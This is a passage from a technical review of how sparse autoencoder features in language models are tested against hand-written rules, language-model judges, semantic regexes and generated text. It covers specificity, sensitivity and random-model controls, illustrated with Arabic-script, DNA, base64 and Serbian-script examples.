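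Bricken and colleagues ranked sensitivity below specificity because this argument does not depend on sensitivity. A feature that fires on half of all Arabic tokens and on nothing else is incomplete, but it still has only one meaning.

Specificity limits how often a second meaning can occur but does not rule one out. Suppose the Arabic feature fires on 70% of Arabic-script tokens, an invented figure. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of tokens and the feature's specificity is 81%, so it would fire on about 1,120 tokens per million, about 210 of them outside Arabic script. An unrelated kind of text that makes up 20 tokens per million could activate the feature every time and still account for less than 2% of its firings. High specificity is therefore good evidence that a feature is unlike a neuron that divides its activity among four common kinds of text, but weaker evidence against a second meaning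 much rarer than the first.

*SAE-Audit* (2026), which used autoencoder features to predict facts about clinical trials, suggests that specificity separates features from other units. A language model named each feature, and the researchers scored the feature on passages written for a different feature's name. Autoencoder features scored 2–4%, while neurons and random directions scored 36–66% because they are active on almost any text.

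### Features chosen because they are easy

Bricken and colleagues chose the four features because it is easy to write rules for their contexts, so the features are not a representative sample of the dictionary. A context with its own alphabet may also be easier for an autoencoder to isolate than one such as fantasy games. Bricken and colleagues present the four results as an existence proof, which is the best way to understand them.

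For the rest of the dictionary, the study relies on a blinded rater, who scored 162 features and neurons on how well an explanation fitted their activations and output weights. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant the rater could not form a hypothesis. This is good evidence that interpretable features are common, but a rater who reads a few examples from each activation level cannot measure specificity as precisely as a rule that labels 40 million tokens.

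Frequent features may be the hardest to generalise to. In a 2026 study of hundreds of autoencoders, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, measured a feature's dominance, its share of the total activation on an input:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{f_i(x)}{\sum_j f_j(x)}$$

The ten most frequently active features typically accounted for 7.8% of the activation on an input, and over 30% in some autoencoders. Features with high average dominance were less interpretable and more redundant than others.

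The Arabic feature is at the other extreme. Even if it fired on every Arabic token, its specificity of 81% means it would be active on only 0.16% of all tokens, so its average dominance could not exceed 0.16%. Success with such a rare feature is weak evidence about features that are active on much of ordinary English text.

### Weak firings and their effects

Only a quarter of the Arabic feature's weakest firings are on Arabic script. Bricken and colleagues accept that their features are probably not completely monosemantic and that "some polysemanticity may be hiding in low activations". They argue that weak firings affect the model less.

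In a one-layer transformer, we can estimate how much less a weak activation affects the output than a strong one. Suppose the feature adds 0.5 to the logit of an Arabic letter for each unit of activation. At an activation of 6, it adds 3, which multiplies the odds of that letter, relative to a token whose logit the feature doesn't change, by about 20. At an activation of 0.5, it adds 0.25 and multiplies the odds by 1.28. If the weak activation occurs in an English sentence where the letter had a one-in-a-million probability, the prediction barely changes.

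This defence concerns the feature's effect, not its meaning. Anyone using the feature to detect Arabic would have to ignore activations below some threshold. The claim of monosemanticity then applies only above that threshold, so it should include the threshold. Zhang and Wang also define monosemanticity this way, by asking whether the inputs with sufficiently large activations have something coherent in common.

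### Several meanings within one context

A feature can fire only on text that matches a broad rule and still respond to unrelated kinds of text. For example, a feature that fired only on Persian poetry and Urdu cricket reports would have a specificity of 100% against the Arabic script rule, but one could reasonably call it polysemantic.

A neuron's measured specificity depends on the rule used to test it. A/neurons/489, the neuron whose activity correlates best with the Arabic feature, responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Its specificity is very low against a rule for Arabic script, but it might look quite specific against a rule for "text that is not English". Zhang and Wang make the general point that monosemanticity is defined relative to a set of concepts at a stated level of detail. A specificity figure for a script rule therefore supports only the qualified claim "one meaning,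 at the level of scripts".

Narrower rules can test for some hidden mixtures. Persian and Urdu use letters that standard Arabic lacks, such as پ and گ, so a researcher could use a rule to select passages with these letters and compare the feature's firing rate there with its rate in other Arabic-script text. Similar rates would support the script label. If the feature fired on nearly all passages in one group and almost none in the other, the label would be too broad.

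A larger dictionary can also reveal finer distinctions, as with base64, but a split does not prove that the original feature was polysemantic. Letters and digits in base64 are both part of the same kind of string. Deciding whether two parts of a context are "unrelated" takes judgement and cannot be done with a string rule.

### Does the match describe the model or the data?

A rule uses only the text, and an autoencoder learns from the activity that the text produces in the model. A feature could therefore match a rule because, for example, Arabic letters tend to occur together in the data, even if the model never used the corresponding direction. Bricken and colleagues tested this by checking how the features affect the model's output. They trained the autoencoder without information about the output, so a sensible effect on the output would be independent evidence that the model uses the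 feature.

The first of these checks used logit weights, the amounts by which an active feature raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. The calculation multiplies the feature's direction by the model's remaining weights, treating the layer normalisation, a rescaling step before the output, as fixed. It then shifts the results so that their median is zero.

For the Arabic feature, most tokens have logit weights near zero, and a small separate cluster with much higher weights consists of Arabic characters and the bytes that begin them. The Hebrew feature has a similar second cluster. The DNA feature's highest logit weights are on combinations such as AGT and GCC. The separation is less sharp for base64, because many tokens, such as "fr", are common both inside and outside it.

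Logit weights could exaggerate a feature's importance if the effects are too small to matter, if other features always suppress the favoured tokens, or if the approximation for layer normalisation is poor. Ablation avoids these problems. Removing the Arabic feature harmed the prediction of Arabic characters, especially where the feature was more active.

The third check was to switch the feature on. Bricken and colleagues gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, separated by commas, which would naturally continue with more numbers. They then sampled new text with the Arabic feature fixed at its highest observed value, a method they call pinned sampling. The generated text matched the feature's label.

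These checks show that the model's predictions depend on the direction in the expected way, but they are weaker evidence that the direction is one of the model's own units. The model predicts Arabic letters after Arabic text, so its output weights must turn its activity on that text into higher scores for those letters. A direction found by averaging that activity would probably raise the same scores.

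### Neurons and a second model

A feature could pass all these tests because the autoencoder had copied an unusually monosemantic neuron. To rule this out for Arabic, Bricken and colleagues searched for neurons with Arabic script among their 20 strongest examples. They found only one neuron, and it had one example in Arabic script and 18 in English. The Arabic feature's direction also combines many neurons. Its coefficients for 27 of them are at least 0.1 in magnitude, and the three largest are negative.

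They then looked for the neuron whose activity correlates most with each feature, and for the most similar feature in B/1, the dictionary for the second transformer. The results were as follows:

| Feature | Most correlated neuron in A | What that neuron responds to | Closest feature in B/1 | Correlation with that feature |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Arabic script | A/neurons/489 | Mixed non-English languages; Arabic is a small sliver | B/1/1334 | 0.91 |
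| DNA | A/neurons/67 | Mostly other text; DNA is a tiny sliver | B/1/3680 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | A/neurons/470 | Base64, code, HTML labels, parts of web addresses | B/1/2165 | 0.85 |
| Hebrew script | A/neurons/489 | Mixed non-English languages | B/1/1901 | 0.92 |

The same neuron is the closest match for both the Arabic and Hebrew features, and its correlation with the Hebrew feature is only 0.1. Bricken and colleagues suggest that languages are natural candidates for sharing a neuron because a passage is rarely in two at once. The autoencoder separated two scripts that this neuron mixes with several others. The neuron closest to the base64 feature has a correlation of only 0.18 with it, and its output weights favour filename endings more than base64.

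All four features have closer matches in the second model than is typical. The median correlation between a feature in A/1 and its closest counterpart in B/1 is 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The four are therefore unusually reproducible as well as easy to test, which is another reason not to generalise from them.

Features from the two models can have similar activations but different logit weights. For the Arabic features, the correlation between logit weights is only 0.23, because thousands of tokens with small, apparently random weights outnumber the Arabic ones. In a more extreme case, two features that fire on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE*, have an activation correlation of 0.98 but a negative correlation between their logit weights. Both give a high weight to the full stop that comes next, and their other weights are mostly noise.

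To reduce the effect of this noise, Bricken and colleagues multiplied a feature's activation at each token by its logit weight for the token that actually came next. Features that fired on the same tokens in both models usually also agreed on this measure, so they contributed to the same predictions.

Finding a similar feature in a second model rules out an accident of one random initialization. It does not show whether the feature comes from the model or from the data, because both transformers learned from the same text and a pattern in that text could produce similar features in both. The base64 neuron in the earlier SoLU model is slightly stronger evidence, because that model had a different activation function and somewhat different training data.

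### Dictionaries from models that learned nothing

A more direct way to separate the model's effect from the data's is to remove what the model learned. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of transformer A and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. Shuffling preserves the distribution of the weights but destroys their arrangement. Many of the new features fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of broad contexts such as LaTeX or program code, and the researchers found no sensible interpretation for them.

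A rule that marks the token "file" would match a single-token feature for "file" almost perfectly, even though the model had learned nothing. High agreement is therefore better evidence of learning when the rule requires information that no single token provides. The DNA rule meets this condition fairly well, since "CAT" could belong to a DNA sequence or a medical report. The script rules mostly do not, because a complete Arabic letter identifies its script by itself.

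It is less clear whether a shuffled model could produce one feature for a whole script. Nothing would make its representations of different Arabic letters similar, which suggests a separate feature for each letter. But attention with random weights still averages over earlier tokens, so a long Arabic passage might leave a recognisable trace in the model's activations. The features for parts of LaTeX and code may arise this way.

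Later work found that the contrast between trained and random models can be much smaller. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared trained language models from the open Pythia family (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with versions whose weights were random. They had a language model describe a sample of features and then use the descriptions to recognise the tokens that activated them. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. A control that gave each token a new random representation every time it occurred scored close to chance.

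This does not contradict the one-layer result, since Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for random models when the models were small. They also found a difference that the scores had missed. For each feature, they took the strongest examples and calculated the entropy of its activation over distinct tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

Here p_t is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. The entropy is zero for a feature that fires on only one token, and log 20, or about 3, for one that divides its activation equally among 20 tokens. In trained models, the entropy rose in later layers. In random models it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way, so their features remained tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues stress that trained models may well contain more meaningful features, but conclude that high average interpretability scores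 do not establish this.

Tests with labels fixed in advance seem to distinguish a trained model's features from a random model's better than automated interpretability does. When Karvonen and colleagues compared the two, the trained model's features were significantly better at predicting labelled concepts but scored only slightly better on automated interpretability. A string rule also supplies fixed labels, so it may share this advantage. However, even an ordinary probe finds less information about such concepts in a random model, which could explain part of the gap.

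### Autoencoders with random parts

One can also keep the trained language model and randomise part of the autoencoder. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this in three ways, mainly with the activity of Gemma-2-2B:

- **Frozen decoder:** the dictionary directions stay at their random starting values.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder weights stay random, so training can change only the thresholds and the dictionary directions.
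- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting value must stay at 0.8 or more.

The researchers report that their baselines scored close to fully trained autoencoders on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on predicting a labelled concept (0.69 against 0.72) and on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The editing test alters feature activations to change a fact, such as the country Paris is in, and checks whether related facts stay the same.

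The result weakens the argument that features are meaningful because they pass causal checks, but the soft-frozen version is less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can have a similarity of up to 0.6 to a target at right angles to that start, whereas two random directions in this model would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The stricter versions did worse in the editing test, scoring roughly 0.57 to 0.63, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the trained autoencoder.

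Korznikov and colleagues also point out that a dictionary with tens of thousands of features will contain some that match a concept by chance. A string rule can find such a chance match whenever someone searches the dictionary for the feature that fits the rule best. A fair control would be to run the same search on a dictionary of equal size from a shuffled model, and on one from a partly frozen autoencoder. If the best Arabic feature in either correlated with the rule at close to 0.74, the original match would be weak evidence of what the model had learned.

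### Script or language

All these controls leave open whether the feature's single meaning is a script or a language, which a Unicode rule cannot settle. The two labels make different predictions when one varies script and language separately:

| Text | Script feature | Arabic-language feature |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic in Arabic script | On | On |
| Persian in Arabic script | On | Off |
| Arabic in Latin letters | Off | On |
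| Persian in Latin letters | Off | Off |

A/1/3450 fires on Persian and Urdu, which is evidence against the narrow language label. The third row would need a separate test because Arabic in Latin letters is probably rare in the data and the rule classifies it as outside the context. A feature could therefore fire on it every time and still have high specificity.

Larger models have features that a rule for an alphabet would describe badly. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) describes features specific to Bulgarian, which shares the Cyrillic alphabet with Russian and Serbian. In the first two layers, these features concern single letters and common suffixes, and in later layers they concern parts of words, then clauses and idioms. A rule that matches Cyrillic might predict many of their firings, but it would also match all Russian text,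 and it could not distinguish a feature for a letter from one for a grammatical construction.

### Serbian in two alphabets

People write Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a short program can convert one into the other without loss, so researchers can change the script of a text and nothing else. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used this property to study Gemma-3-27B, a multilingual model from Google. He took 300 professionally translated sentences in English, Russian and Serbian, converted the Serbian from Cyrillic to Latin, and added paraphrases that native speakers had checked.

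For each text, he recorded which features were active at the last token. He compared two texts by dividing the number of features active on both by the number active on at least one, a measure called Jaccard similarity. The averages over all 62 layers were:

| What differs | Texts compared | Overlap |
|---|---|---:|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin | 0.73 |
| Wording | English sentence and its paraphrase | 0.63 |
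| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| Script, wording and language | English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| All of these and meaning | English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

If each text activates 15 features, an overlap of 0.73 means that about 13 are the same, 0.39 means about 8, and 0.13 means three or four. Changing the alphabet therefore affected the features less than changing the language or even the wording. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026), a smaller study of 30 sentences, found a similar pattern. The overlap between scripts was 0.58 for identical sentences and 0.28 for unrelated ones, and the overlap for identical sentences rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest.

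The choice of the last token probably affects these figures. A sentence usually ends in a full stop, which is the same character in both alphabets. A feature like A/1/3450, which fires on the letters of a script, could be active on every word of a sentence but inactive on the full stop, so the method may undercount script features. A token-by-token comparison, like the one used with string rules, would detect them.

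Karne then tested individual features with labels such as "Olympic athletes" or "political leaders". He selected features that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and counted how often they failed to fire on the same content in another form:

| Text | Misses in layer 16 | Misses in layer 53 |
|---|---:|---:|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 16.6% | 15.4% |
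| Serbian in Latin script | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian in Cyrillic script | 21.3% | 34.6% |

In layer 53, the features missed Cyrillic text 1.35 times as often as Latin text (95% range 1.23 to 1.48). The two versions have the same words and meaning, so these features depend partly on the script, even though their labels mention only content. In layer 16, the ratio was 1.02, which is compatible with no difference.

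The comparison between scripts is more reliable than the one between languages. Karne selected the features by their response to English and Russian, so they were more likely to respond to other versions of those texts. Neither Serbian script had this advantage. He suggests that the features respond less reliably to forms of text that were rare in training, and cites estimates that Serbian makes up less than 0.3% of web pages and that Latin script accounts for about 70% of Serbian usage. The study didn't test this explanation directly or check whether a more general feature fired in place of the missing one. If one did, the model might have lost no information.

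Other experiments found a much stronger dependence on script. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) converted languages such as Hindi into Latin letters and identified the features most closely associated with each version. The overlap between the features for the original and converted versions was typically below 0.3, and the overlap with English was close to zero. Shuffling the words within each sentence had less effect, particularly for languages with distinctive scripts, where the overlap often exceeded 0.7.

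The two results conflict less than they seem to. Verma and colleagues selected features that are active mainly in one language, which favours features that respond to that language's characters, while Karne's overlap figures include every active feature. Converted Hindi is also less natural than Serbian in either alphabet, so the model may have seen little text like it. A model can have some features that respond to script and others that respond to content, and A/1/3450 may be a script feature.

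The Serbian design would be harder to apply to Arabic script. Hindi and Urdu are closely related languages written in different scripts, and Urdu uses a form of Arabic script, but their vocabularies differ and their letters don't map cleanly onto each other. A feature that fired on Urdu but not on Hindi could be responding to the words as well as to the script.

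## Rules written by machines and tests that need no rule

Most of the hand-written rules described so far test a single feature. For each one, someone had to choose the context, write the code and read the errors. This was practical for four features in a dictionary of 4,096, but the largest dictionary Templeton and colleagues trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet has about 34 million. About 65% of those features never fired on a sample of ten million tokens, leaving nearly 12 million that did. If each rule took an hour, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need almost 6,000 years to write rules for them all.

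Even with unlimited time, no one could write string rules that capture most of these features. They respond to things like neuroscience, tourist attractions or mistakes in program code, which pose the same problem for a string rule as text about fantasy games. The Golden Gate Bridge feature fires on descriptions of the bridge in Chinese, Russian and Greek, and on photographs of it. A list of names could cover the languages, but no string rule can match a photograph.

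### A language model as the judge

Templeton and colleagues therefore had another language model, Claude 3 Opus, grade the text on which a feature fires. It compared each passage with the feature's proposed label on a four-point scale:

| Score | How the label relates to the text |
|---:|---|
| 3 | It cleanly identifies the text that activates the feature |
| 2 | It is loosely related to that text, or related to the passage near it |
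| 1 | It is only vaguely related, or related to a more distant part of the passage |
| 0 | It is irrelevant to the whole passage |

They graded roughly 1,000 firings for each of four features with straightforward labels and plotted the scores against activation. The strongest firings were all highly consistent with the labels, and the weaker ones were less so, as with the Arabic feature. They also compared randomly chosen features with randomly chosen neurons, which hand-written rules could not have done, and found the features significantly more specific than the neurons.

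A sample of 1,000 firings is large enough to estimate specificity to within about three percentage points. Sensitivity is much harder to measure this way, because a language model has to read every passage in the corpus to find examples independently of the feature. When the concept is rare, nearly all of those passages don't contain it.

Templeton and colleagues acknowledge they had more difficulty with sensitivity. They add that a feature may represent something narrower than its label, and would then not respond reliably to text chosen to fit the label. They made only a basic check, using the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. In every language tested, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature.

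### Searching a corpus for the misses

Two months later, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson tried to measure sensitivity by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens for each of the same four concepts. The ratings ran from 0 (not relevant) to 10 (maximally relevant), and the main analysis used snippets rated 9 or higher. They counted a feature as detecting the concept if it was active anywhere in the snippet, which is more lenient than a token-by-token comparison.

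The Golden Gate Bridge was too rare, even in about 20 million tokens of text. The other three features did not activate in most of the snippets where their concept was present. For example, a passage about the growth of nerve fibres in the central nervous system received a 10 for neuroscience, but the "brain sciences" feature did not activate on any of its tokens. A passage about the temple of Angkor Wat received a 9 for tourist attractions, but the feature with that label did not activate either.

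Other features covered some of the gaps. One tends to fire very close to the word "brain", where the brain sciences feature often does not. Another, which responds to the history of tourist attractions, fired in every snippet rated at least 9 for that concept. No single feature did this for neuroscience or transit infrastructure, and the most responsive feature for transit had no clear meaning. Anthropic's researchers conclude that one feature's sensitivity does not show how well the whole dictionary represents a concept. The companion features for Arabic and base64 also support this conclusion.

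The judge's mistakes also matter more here than in the specificity test, because for a rare concept a few wrongly high ratings lower the measured sensitivity as much as an overly broad string rule does. Different versions of Claude usually agreed with one another, but the researchers measured this agreement on snippets where the feature was active. Human spot checks supported the high ratings given to snippets where the feature was inactive.

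### Expressions that can refer to meanings

The label itself is another source of error. "Discussions of neuroscience and related academic research" does not specify whether a passage about nerve fibres counts. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, developed a stricter notation after surveying thousands of features by hand. It borrows the structure of regular expressions but lets a part of the expression stand for a meaning:

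| Part | Example | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `[:symbol color:]` | The exact string "color" |
| Lexeme | `[:lexeme color:]` | Forms of the word, such as "colors" and "coloring" |
| Field | `[:field color:]` | Members of the category, such as "red" and "blue" |
| Context | `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` | "Blue" in "a blue state" but not in "blue skies" |

The symbol, lexeme and field are the primitives, and the context is one of the modifiers. The other modifiers put parts in sequence, allow alternatives with a vertical bar, or make a part optional with a question mark. This expression combines several of them:

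`[:field color:]([:symbol and:]|[:symbol or:])[:field color:]`

The pattern requires a colour, then "and" or "or", then another colour, so it matches "black and white" and "green or yellow". An ordinary program can find the "and" or "or" and could look up the colours in a list, but "salmon and white" would then match both in a sentence about striped curtains and in one about salmon and white wine. Telling these apart requires understanding the sentence.

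In the study, GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, writes an expression from a feature's ten strongest examples. In a separate request, it is given the expression with a mix of random passages and passages that activate the feature, and labels which ones match. A semantic regex is therefore a more precise label for a language model to apply, but it lacks the independence and low running cost of a string rule. Expressions made only of symbols are an exception, since one could translate them into ordinary regular expressions and run them on a whole corpus. One would still have to choose how to treat capital letters, because the notation doesn't specify whether "fruit" also matches "Fruit".

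Boggust and colleagues tested 100 features per layer from each of three sets of autoencoders and compared the expressions with prose descriptions. The table gives average scores on four of their six measures, with the better of two prose methods first and semantic regexes second:

| Measure | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B, 16,000 features | Gemma-2-2B, 65,000 features |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clarity | 0.70 / 0.68 | 0.59 / 0.57 | 0.45 / 0.47 |
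| Detection | 0.86 / 0.81 | 0.86 / 0.79 | 0.85 / 0.79 |
| Purity | 0.78 / 0.66 | 0.77 / 0.58 | 0.75 / 0.59 |
| Faithfulness | 0.52 / 0.37 | 0.49 / 0.38 | 0.40 / 0.28 |

Clarity measures whether new text written to fit the description activates the feature more than random text does. Detection averages the share of activating passages that match the description and the share of random passages that do not. Purity uses the same kind of judgment but reports average precision, which summarizes the precision-recall curve. To measure faithfulness, the researchers strengthen the feature and check whether the model then writes text that fits the description.

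Boggust and colleagues call semantic regexes and prose descriptions equally accurate. The figures support this on clarity, but the better prose method did better on the other three measures in all three sets. The comparison was slightly uneven, because that method used 20 examples of each feature and the semantic regexes used ten. GPT-4o-mini also had to learn the notation from a short explanation, and it sometimes misread an expression. Using a stronger model, GPT-4o, on a sample of GPT-2 features left the gaps in detection and purity almost unchanged.

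A high detection score is also weaker evidence than it seems when a feature is rare, because detection has the same weakness as textbook specificity. A description that matches every activating passage and 10% of random ones would still score 0.95.

The notation has clearer advantages in length and consistency. The median expression had 41 characters, compared with 139 for the better prose method. When the researchers repeated the procedure with different examples of the same feature, they got an identical expression 33.6% of the time, while that prose method never produced an identical description. This consistency makes it easier to notice that two features do the same thing.

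However, short expressions can leave out important details. In a study with 24 AI practitioners, who wrote phrases to activate a feature from its description, semantic regexes did at least as well as prose for nine of 12 features. One exception was a feature that fires on days of the week within full sentences. Its expression, `[:field days of the week:]`, didn't mention full sentences, so many participants wrote only "Monday", which barely activated the feature.

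Writing an expression with GPT-4o-mini cost about 0.02 cents per feature at the time. At that rate, expressions for all 34 million features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would cost about $7,000. Checking the expressions costs extra, and the price rises with each passage the judge reads.

### Regular expressions for groups of features

Lu and colleagues also had a language model write the rules, but their rules are ordinary regular expressions that run without a language model. They were building a router, a program that decides which of several language models should answer a query. Routers usually run a neural network on the query first. Lu and colleagues wanted to replace that network with a few properties that a program could read directly from the text, and they used sparse autoencoder features to get ideas for these properties.

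Their method, RegexRoute, has five steps:

1. Record how strongly each of 16,384 features from a Gemma-2-2B autoencoder fires in each of about 20,000 documents.
2. Sort the features into 128 groups according to how strongly their totals correlate across documents. The average group has 128 features and the largest has 439.
3. Give Claude Opus 5 the published descriptions of a group's features and the tokens associated with them, and ask for three regular expressions. Each comes with a way to turn its matches into a number, such as their count or their frequency per word.
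4. Score the three candidates on two thirds of the documents, return the scores to Claude, and ask for three more.
5. Keep the best of the six and score it on the remaining third.

The instructions forbid topic words, such as "dragon", and allow only features of form, such as digits, punctuation, capital letters and layout. For example, an expression that counts digits would give "Add 17 and 8." a value of 3.

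To score an expression, Lu and colleagues compare its value for each document with the number of times the group's features fire there. A token on which five features of the group fire counts five times. The measure of agreement is Kendall's tau, which depends only on how the two quantities rank the documents. If they put C pairs of documents in the same order and D pairs in opposite orders, and there are no ties, then

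$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

A value of 1 means the same ranking, and unrelated rankings give a value near 0. The study uses a version with a correction for ties. These are the results for 128 groups on the held-out documents, with the last column calculated as if there were no ties:

| What the language model received | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---:|---:|
| No information about the features | 0.29 | 64% |
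| Descriptions and tokens | 0.39 | 69% |
| Descriptions, tokens and scores from the first round | 0.47 | 74% |

The features' descriptions and feedback on the first candidates both helped. Each variant had six attempts per expression, so the improvement did not come from extra tries.

Even a tau of 1 would be a much weaker result than a match between individual tokens. Take an expression that counts digits and an invented group of features that fires only on units of measurement, such as "grams" and "metres":

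| Document | Digits | Firings on units | Tokens where both are on |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Short email | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Recipe | 24 | 12 | 0 |
| Technical data sheet | 300 | 110 | 0 |

The two columns rank the documents identically, so tau is 1. But if the tokenizer separates digits from units, the expression and the features never mark the same token, so the features would have a specificity and a sensitivity of zero against the digit rule.

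Document length can produce agreement in a similar way. A long document contains more digits, more commas and more firings of most features than a short one, so unrelated counts tend to rise together. The target is also a total for about 128 features, and a good match with the total could hide a poor match with any one of them.

The second round also adjusts the expressions to fit the features, which would make a test of the features' meaning circular. None of this is a problem for routing, where an expression only has to be useful. Routing with the 128 expressions was about as accurate as routing with the best neural network in the comparison (76.43% against 76.41%). Expressions written without any information about the features reached 75.67%, so good routing is also weak evidence that the expressions match the features.

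### New texts in place of a description

All of these methods compare a feature with a description of it, such as a label or an expression. In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues used short token patterns with wildcards, which a program fits to the activating text. If a feature doesn't activate on text that matches its description, the description could be too broad or the feature could be incomplete. Tian and colleagues remove this ambiguity by measuring sensitivity without a description.

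For each feature, the test uses 15 passages that activate it, made up of the ten strongest and five from a sample that favours higher activations. Each passage includes up to ten tokens on either side of the activating one. GPT-4.1-mini receives these passages with the activating tokens marked and writes ten new ones. It is told to keep whatever all the examples share and to vary the rest about as much as the examples do. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it, and a miss is a new passage that does not. In early trials, adding an automatically generated description of the feature to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate it, apparently because the descriptions were sometimes too general.

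A miss could still occur because the writing model produced a poor passage, so people compared 62 of the missed passages and 24 real examples with other real examples of the same features, without knowing which passages were which. They judged 79% of the misses indistinguishable from the examples and only one unrelated. They judged 83% of the 24 real examples indistinguishable. With so few real examples, the small difference between the two percentages is uncertain, but most of the misses were clearly fair tests.

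Most features did well, including most of those in a dictionary of one million features for Gemma-2-2B. Of the 82 features that had high interpretability scores but fired on half or fewer of the new passages, 23 fired on at most a fifth, and eight on none. Three of the eight may have failed to fire because the writing model put the relevant words at the very start of the passage. The correlation between sensitivity and the interpretability score was only 0.24, so a high score on one only weakly predicts a high score on the other.

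Larger dictionaries had less sensitive features. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with one million. The decline remained after Tian and colleagues controlled for how often features fire. Sensitivity rose with the number of features active per token. Both trends are consistent with the results for first-letter features. Matryoshka autoencoders also became less sensitive as they grew, although they had the least absorption in the comparison by Karvonen and colleagues.

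These averages leave out many features. The method includes a feature only if it has 15 activating passages in two million tokens and at least 90% of the shortened passages still activate it. These requirements excluded 51% of the sampled features at the smallest size and 79% at the largest, though other cutoffs for the shortened passages gave the same trend. Scores for single features are also rough, because each is based on ten passages. A feature with a true sensitivity of 70% would score 90% or more about 15% of the time.

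The method also cannot find parts of the context that the examples leave out. If an Arabic feature fired only on news reports, the writing model would produce more news reports, and the feature could score 100%. Similarly, the brain sciences feature in Claude 3 Sonnet might do well on this test and still fail to fire on the passage about nerve fibres.

### Choosing a test

When a context has a recognisable form, a hand-written rule is still the only one of these methods that measures both specificity and sensitivity, token by token, with little effort. For an abstract concept, a reasonable start is to have a language model grade a sample of the feature's firings and then to test the feature on generated text. Reading a large random sample is worth the effort when it matters whether the feature catches every kind of example, as with a feature meant to detect harmful requests.

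| Method | What it measures | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | Specificity and sensitivity for every token in a corpus | A person's time for each context, then almost nothing | Mislabels text at the edges of the context, such as spaces in DNA, or similar formats, such as hexadecimal strings |
| Machine-written rule | How well a pattern derived from the features predicts them on new text, sometimes only by document | A few requests to a language model per rule; string patterns then run almost free, but parts that stand for meanings need a judge | Matches something that accompanies the feature, or fits the feature without having an independent meaning |
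| Language model as judge | Specificity, from a sample of firings; sensitivity, from a large random sample | About 1,000 ratings per feature for specificity in the Claude 3 Sonnet study, and 160,000 per concept for sensitivity | Applies a vague label too generously; a few wrong ratings can outnumber the real examples of a rare concept |
| Generated text | Sensitivity to text that resembles the feature's own examples | One writing request per feature, plus running the model on the results | Overlooks parts of the context that the examples do not contain, and leaves out rare features |
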